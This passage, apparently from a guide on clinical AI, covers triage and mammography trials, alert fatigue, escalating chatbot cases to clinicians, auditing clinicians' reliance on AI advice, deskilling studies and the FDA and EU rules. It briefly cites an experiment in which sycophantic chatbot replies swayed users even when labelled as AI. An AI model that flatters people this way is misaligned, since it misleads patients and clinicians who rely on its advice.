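The tool added much less time in this trial. The median consultation was 11 minutes in both groups, although consultations tended to be slightly longer with AI Consult. The model cost about four US cents per patient. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospitalisations to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial, and two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

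### Deciding how many radiologists read a mammogram

Escalation can also mean adding a second reviewer to the riskiest cases. In the Swedish mammography trial mentioned at the start, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination.

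*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. That makes about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a 45% reduction. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the actual reduction in reading work as 44.2%.

The most important question was whether single reading would miss more cancers. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Among the 105,934 women in the trial, there were 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial narrowly ruled out an increase of more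 than 20%, as it was designed to do, but it doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (its specificity). The AI both chose the number of readers and marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

This is much stronger evidence for risk-based escalation than any chatbot study provides, but the setting was also safer. A low score reduced the number of radiologists from two to one, so a clinician was always involved. The second reader was already part of the screening service, and follow-up could reveal cancers that screening had missed. When a chatbot gives a patient at home a low urgency rating, there may be no clinician involved, and the service may never learn that the rating was wrong.

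### Alert fatigue

People who see too many false or trivial alerts tend to start dismissing all of them, including the important ones. Because of this alert fatigue, a designer can't set the threshold by looking at each case separately. For an intervention, *d* is the chance that the user reads the warning and changes course, and each unnecessary warning may lower *d* for the next one.

Which alert setting is better depends on how often clinicians act on the alerts, as well as on how accurate the alerts are. Suppose 1,000 visits include 20 serious errors (the numbers are invented). A sensitive setting produces 300 alerts and flags 18 of the errors, while a strict one produces 60 alerts and flags 14. If clinicians act on 40% of the correct alerts with the sensitive setting and 80% with the strict one, they fix about 7 errors with the sensitive setting and 11 with the strict one. If they acted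 on 80% with both, they would fix about 14 with the sensitive setting and 11 with the strict one.

Penda ran into several causes of alert fatigue. Early versions showed too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, so the team relaxed that rule but still showed a red alert when vital signs were missing. Acknowledging one pop-up could also set off another, until engineers changed the trigger. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

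The timing of the check matters too. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. The team added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

Korom and colleagues did not measure how clinicians' responses changed with the number of alerts, so another clinic can't use their study to decide how many is too many. The clinic can find out by recording, for each type of alert, how often it appears, how often independent reviewers think it was right, and how often users act on it. It should rewrite or downgrade alerts that are usually wrong. If users ignore alerts that are usually right, the clinic should ask them why before making those alerts less prominent, because doing so could be dangerous.

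### Handing the case to a clinician

Escalation protects a patient only if someone accepts the case in time. OpenAI's figures, reported by Digital Health Insights (2026), suggest that about 70% of health conversations with its chatbot happen outside normal clinic hours. Suppose a service has 1,000 conversations a day and escalates 6% of them. At eight minutes each, those 60 cases would fill a clinician's eight-hour day. If the escalated cases follow OpenAI's pattern and the clinician works only normal hours, about 42 of the 60 will arrive when the clinician is off duty.

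A service in this position can hire more staff, share an out-of-hours team or escalate fewer low-risk cases, but it shouldn't raise the threshold for escalating emergencies to fit the rota. If staff don't open the queue until morning, *d* is close to zero for emergencies, so the system needs to send those patients directly to emergency care.

The service should name who receives each kind of case, how quickly they must accept it, and who takes the case if they don't. The handover should include the patient's own words, the reason for the escalation, any unanswered questions and the advice already given. The software should record when someone opens the case and what they do, because the infant's death at Penda showed that an alert in a log may never have reached anyone. The clinician also needs enough time and authority for an effective review.

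Telling the breathless woman at eleven at night that "A clinician will review your message" could be as dangerous as telling her she has anxiety. A safer reply would be: "New breathlessness and a sore calf soon after surgery can mean a blood clot in the lung. Call an ambulance now. Don't wait for a reply from us." If she says she would rather sleep on it, the chatbot should ask what is stopping her from calling and offer to connect her to an emergency line, while still making clear that she needs help now.

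Before launch, the service can send simulated emergencies through the system at night and on weekends, including some in which the patient refuses to go for emergency care. It should count how many reach a person within the time limit and record what the chatbot tells the patient when nobody answers.

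## Monitoring reliance after launch and meeting the rules

Testing before launch can't show how people will use a system a year later. By then the supplier may have changed the model, clinicians will have grown used to the system, and the patients may be different.

Clinicians may not notice that a system is failing, because they see its results one patient at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes a later study of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false.

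### What to log

| Record | For the breathless woman | Why the clinic needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice as displayed, with the model and interface versions | "Anxiety", with its wording, sources and any confidence signal | To connect a change in behaviour to a change in the product |
| The clinician's first view, where available | "Possible clot" | To calculate RAIR and RSR |
| The final decision and the time taken | Sent home after 40 seconds | To see whether the advice changed the decision and whether there was time to check it |
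| The later outcome | Clot found six days later | To establish whether the advice was right |

Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgement in every case before they see the model's output. A busy clinic could ask for this in a random fifth of cases, provided that the software selects them. Otherwise clinicians may choose easy cases.

Outcomes are the hardest item to collect. If the woman goes home and another hospital finds the clot, her GP's records may show only that she didn't come back. The clinic should treat a missing outcome as unknown, not as a success, and phone a random sample of patients to find out what happened.

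Sánchez cites an opinion article in which Sokol recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a system's recommendation, giving a reason other than that the system produced it. An auditor would learn more from a short note about the patient's leg than from a ticked box.

### Why a low override rate is hard to interpret

Many dashboards will show how often clinicians override the AI, because software can count overrides without any record of who was right. Clinicians may rarely override the AI because its advice is good or because nobody is checking it.

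Suppose two clinics each receive 10,000 recommendations a year, of which 200 are wrong (the numbers are invented). Clinicians at Clinic A check carefully and override 120 of the wrong recommendations and 98 of the right ones. Clinicians at Clinic B hardly check, but override 218 recommendations for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as habit. By chance, about 4 of those are wrong. Both clinics have an override rate of 2.2%, but Clinic A accepts 80 wrong recommendations and Clinic B accepts about 196.

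Auditing the overrides would show that most of Clinic B's are mistaken, but it would miss the errors that clinicians accepted at either clinic, which are the ones that reach patients. An audit therefore also has to include accepted advice.

### What an audit of 500 cases can measure

Independent clinicians can review a random sample of the advice. If 2% of the advice is wrong, a sample of 500 will contain about 10 wrong recommendations. If the clinic's clinicians resisted 6 of those 10, the estimated resistance rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%, so the clinic can't tell whether its clinicians catch more than half of the errors.

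RSR is even harder to estimate. If clinicians were initially right in 70% of the cases with wrong advice, only about seven of the 500 cases count towards it. A margin of error of ten percentage points either way requires about 92 such cases, which would mean auditing roughly 6,600 decisions. At ten minutes each, the audit would take experts 1,100 hours.

The random audit is still worth doing because it gives a reasonable estimate of the AI's error rate. Finding 10 errors in 500 cases puts the rate between about 1.1% and 3.6%.

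### Targeted sampling

Reviewers can find more errors by looking where errors are likely. Amoei and colleagues suggest targeting rare, atypical or urgent cases, answers with unsupported citations, and answers that change when the model is run again.

Suppose such triggers flag 2,000 of the 10,000 cases, and these contain 160 of the 200 errors. An audit of 500 flagged cases would then find about 40 errors instead of 10. But clinicians may also be more careful with these cases. If they resist 70% of the errors in flagged cases and 20% of the errors in the rest, the audit will show resistance of about 70%, although it is 60% across all 200 errors.

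The clinic can correct for this by also sampling unflagged cases and weighting the two groups by their real sizes. The correction will be imprecise, since 500 unflagged cases would contain only two or three errors. Amoei and colleagues would have reviewers check flagged cases instead of a fixed share of all cases. But dropping the random sample entirely seems unwise, because the clinic would never learn which errors its triggers miss.

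Other ways of choosing cases distort the estimate much more.

| Cases audited | Errors found | Estimated resistance to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Few | Unbiased but very imprecise |
| Cases flagged as risky | Many | Too high if clinicians are also more careful with them |
| Overrides only | Only errors that clinicians rejected | Always 100% |
| Patients who came back or went to hospital | Mostly errors that clinicians accepted | Far too low |

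Reviewing patients who came back is still a good way to discover how the system fails. The clinic just shouldn't calculate RSR from them.

### Test cases with known errors

A clinic can plant wrong recommendations in fictional cases to get enough of them to measure how often clinicians override wrong advice. Clinics A and B have identical overall override rates, but if each planted 100 wrong recommendations, clinicians would override about 60 at Clinic A and 2 at Clinic B.

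The test must never alter the advice about a real patient. The clinic creates a fictional patient, places the case in the ordinary queue, and has the software block any prescription, referral or message that results. As soon as the clinician makes a decision, the software shows that the case was a test and explains the error. Staff should know in advance that such tests happen, but not which cases they are.

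In some test cases, the AI's advice must be correct, or a clinician who rejects everything would pass. The wrong advice in the other cases should come from the system's actual errors, with identifying details removed.

If 20 clinicians each receive one test case with a wrong recommendation and one with a right recommendation every month, they will see 240 wrong test recommendations a year. If their initial answers are right in 70% of these cases, the clinic can estimate RSR to within about seven percentage points either way. The margin is somewhat wider in practice because each clinician contributes several cases. The tests barely change how reliable the system seems. A clinician who reads 200 real answers a month, four of them wrong, would see the error rate rise from 2% to about 2.5%.

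The method has drawbacks. Clinicians can't examine a fictional patient, so the test measures whether they would ask for an examination, not how well they would do it. It also takes time from real patients, so the software should hold test cases back when the queue is long. One case a month is far too few to judge an individual, and if managers use the results to punish individuals, clinicians will focus on spotting the tests.

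A service that advises patients directly can't plant errors this way, because its users are asking about their own health. It has to test volunteers on written cases and follow up a random sample of real users.

### When to test again

Amoei and colleagues would require a new audit after any material change of version or any safety signal, and would give named people the power to pause the tool. They acknowledge that this will be hardest where suppliers update often. A clinic can reduce the work by matching the test to the change:

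- **A new model or new instructions to it:** rerun a fixed set of old cases, compare the advice, and then repeat the test with clinicians.
- **A new tone, persona or confidence display:** check that the medical content is unchanged, then compare RAIR and RSR between the old and new versions.
- **A new interface:** repeat the test with clinicians even if the advice is identical, because moving a warning or adding an "accept all" button can change how they check.
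- **New patients, new staff or less time per case:** run a fresh audit, because the old error rate and RSR may no longer apply.
- **A sudden change in the log:** investigate if clinicians start accepting advice much faster or overriding it much less, even if nobody has announced an update.

Amoei and colleagues also warn that a model can become more accurate on average while making more of the same errors as clinicians. A rise in these shared errors deserves investigation, but it isn't enough reason to withdraw a model. Suppose that, in their example of 1,000 cases, a new version cuts the errors that only the model makes from 60 to 20 but raises shared errors from 15 to 30, so the cases where only the clinician is wrong fall from 80 to 65. If RAIR and RSR are both 60%, the old version leads to 48 corrections and 24 new errors, a net gain of 24 cases. The new version leads to 39 corrections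 and 8 new errors, a net gain of 31, so it is better overall even though shared errors have doubled.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on AI may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It looked only at procedures done without AI, in the three months before and after the centres introduced it.

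Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). One of the researchers, Marcin Romańczyk, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and speculated that over-reliance was partly responsible.

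The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the fall. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and Sánchez adds that seasonal variation or an existing trend could also explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

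*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian study, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

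| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. Six doctors found polyps less often, five more often and two about as often.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. If so, doctors could regain their skill after a hospital stops using AI, but an outage lasting an afternoon would probably be too short for that.

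The Norwegian result is also compatible with a real loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors gained no detectable benefit from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues see the same difficulty in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI stayed steady after AI was introduced.

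Sánchez's review found no direct evidence on loss of skill outside colonoscopy, so nobody knows whether GPs who use chatbots get worse at diagnosis. AHRQ suggests that clinicians who let AI write their notes may also remember less about their patients, since people remember information better when they produce it themselves.

A clinic that tracks only its results with AI could miss much of a decline in its clinicians' unaided skill. In the invented hospital audit, clinicians were right in 70% of cases unaided and in 82.8% with the plain version of the AI. If their unaided accuracy fell to 64% and nothing else changed, accuracy with the AI would fall only to about 80.2%, so the hospital would see less than half of the loss until the system went down. Recording clinicians' first answers before the AI's advice appears gives a running measure of unaided skill, though clinicians may put less effort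 into those answers if they know that help is coming. Occasional sessions with the AI switched off would be a useful second check.

### The rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and in January 2026 the FDA issued non-binding guidance on how it interprets the exemption. The guidance replaced a 2022 version that critics said imposed unnecessary conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

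Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from recognised kinds of medical information, and must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The agency uses automation bias to interpret that last criterion. It describes errors of commission and omission much as Skitka does, and reasons that the bias increases in urgent situations because users lack time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore doesn't qualify for the exemption. A tool that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may be exempt from device regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is not.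 A tool meant to help a GP decide whether a breathless patient must go to hospital tonight would probably also count as a device.

The FDA also recommends that the software state its intended users, describe how developers validated it, and point out missing information. These features are sensible and make checking possible, but they are not evidence that anyone checks. The agency says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing, so a product could qualify even if nobody had measured its users' RSR.

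The exemption covers only software for professionals. The agency says software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, though it applies more lenient policies to some low-risk products. General chatbots are harder to classify because the definition depends on what the maker intends the product to do. A company that offers a chatbot for general information may avoid device review even if millions of people use it to interpret their symptoms.

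### The rules in the European Union

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. An amending law that took effect on 27 July left Article 14 unchanged but postponed the high-risk rules. The official text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives two dates:

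- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices.

A hospital buying a system now may wait much longer for this protection. If a system is already on the market by the relevant date, the high-risk rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for products covered by other safety laws that protect people at least as well, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. A buyer who wants these features should put them in the contract, along with access to the logs.

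The same law softened the duty to train staff. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. A stricter rule might not have helped much, since errors planted in ChatGPT's output still misled physicians who had received 20 hours of training.

Article 14 usually won't cover a general chatbot that its maker doesn't intend for medical use, no matter how many patients consult it. The Act requires that users be told they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious, but in the earlier experiment, labelling sycophantic replies as AI did not make them less influential.

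### Lawsuits over chatbots

Where regulators have set no specific rule, courts may have to decide what a chatbot's maker owes its users. Private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over harm they allege is linked to ChatGPT. OpenAI has denied liability in earlier suits and added safeguards to the product.

### Who is responsible when nobody had time to check

Sánchez cites Sokol's report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI use may have been a factor. Britain's medical regulator has also received referrals about doctors misusing AI.

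If a hospital requires a doctor to approve 60 AI-drafted replies an hour and a real check takes four minutes, the doctor can check only 15 of them. The other 45 go out under the doctor's name without a proper check. If 2% of those are wrong, about seven wrong replies will reach patients in an eight-hour day, including the one that attributes the woman's breathlessness to anxiety.

The case against the doctor is that she signed the reply and could have refused to. Patients are entitled to assume that a doctor has read what she signs, and if doctors were never held responsible for what they approve, some would stop reading even when they had time. But a junior doctor may lose her job for refusing, and she can't choose which 15 replies to read without knowing where the errors are.

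The hospital bears more of the responsibility because it set the pace and could have known from its own log that nobody could check at that speed. The supplier is also responsible if it sold the product by promising time savings that were possible only without checking. This is a moral judgement, and courts may divide liability differently. Article 26 of the AI Act, which will apply on the same dates as Article 14, requires organisations using high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, though support would be of little use without it.

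Blaming the doctor is also unlikely to prevent future errors. In Liu and Wu's experiment, telling physicians they were fully responsible made no measurable difference to their accuracy. A doctor should still be held responsible for skipping a check she had time to make, or for ignoring a danger sign she had seen.

Before launch, the hospital can measure how long a real check takes, limit the number of cases per hour to match, and let doctors mark a case "not reviewed" without penalty. If doctors don't have four minutes to check every reply, the hospital should send them only the riskiest cases and tell the other patients that no clinician has read the reply they received.
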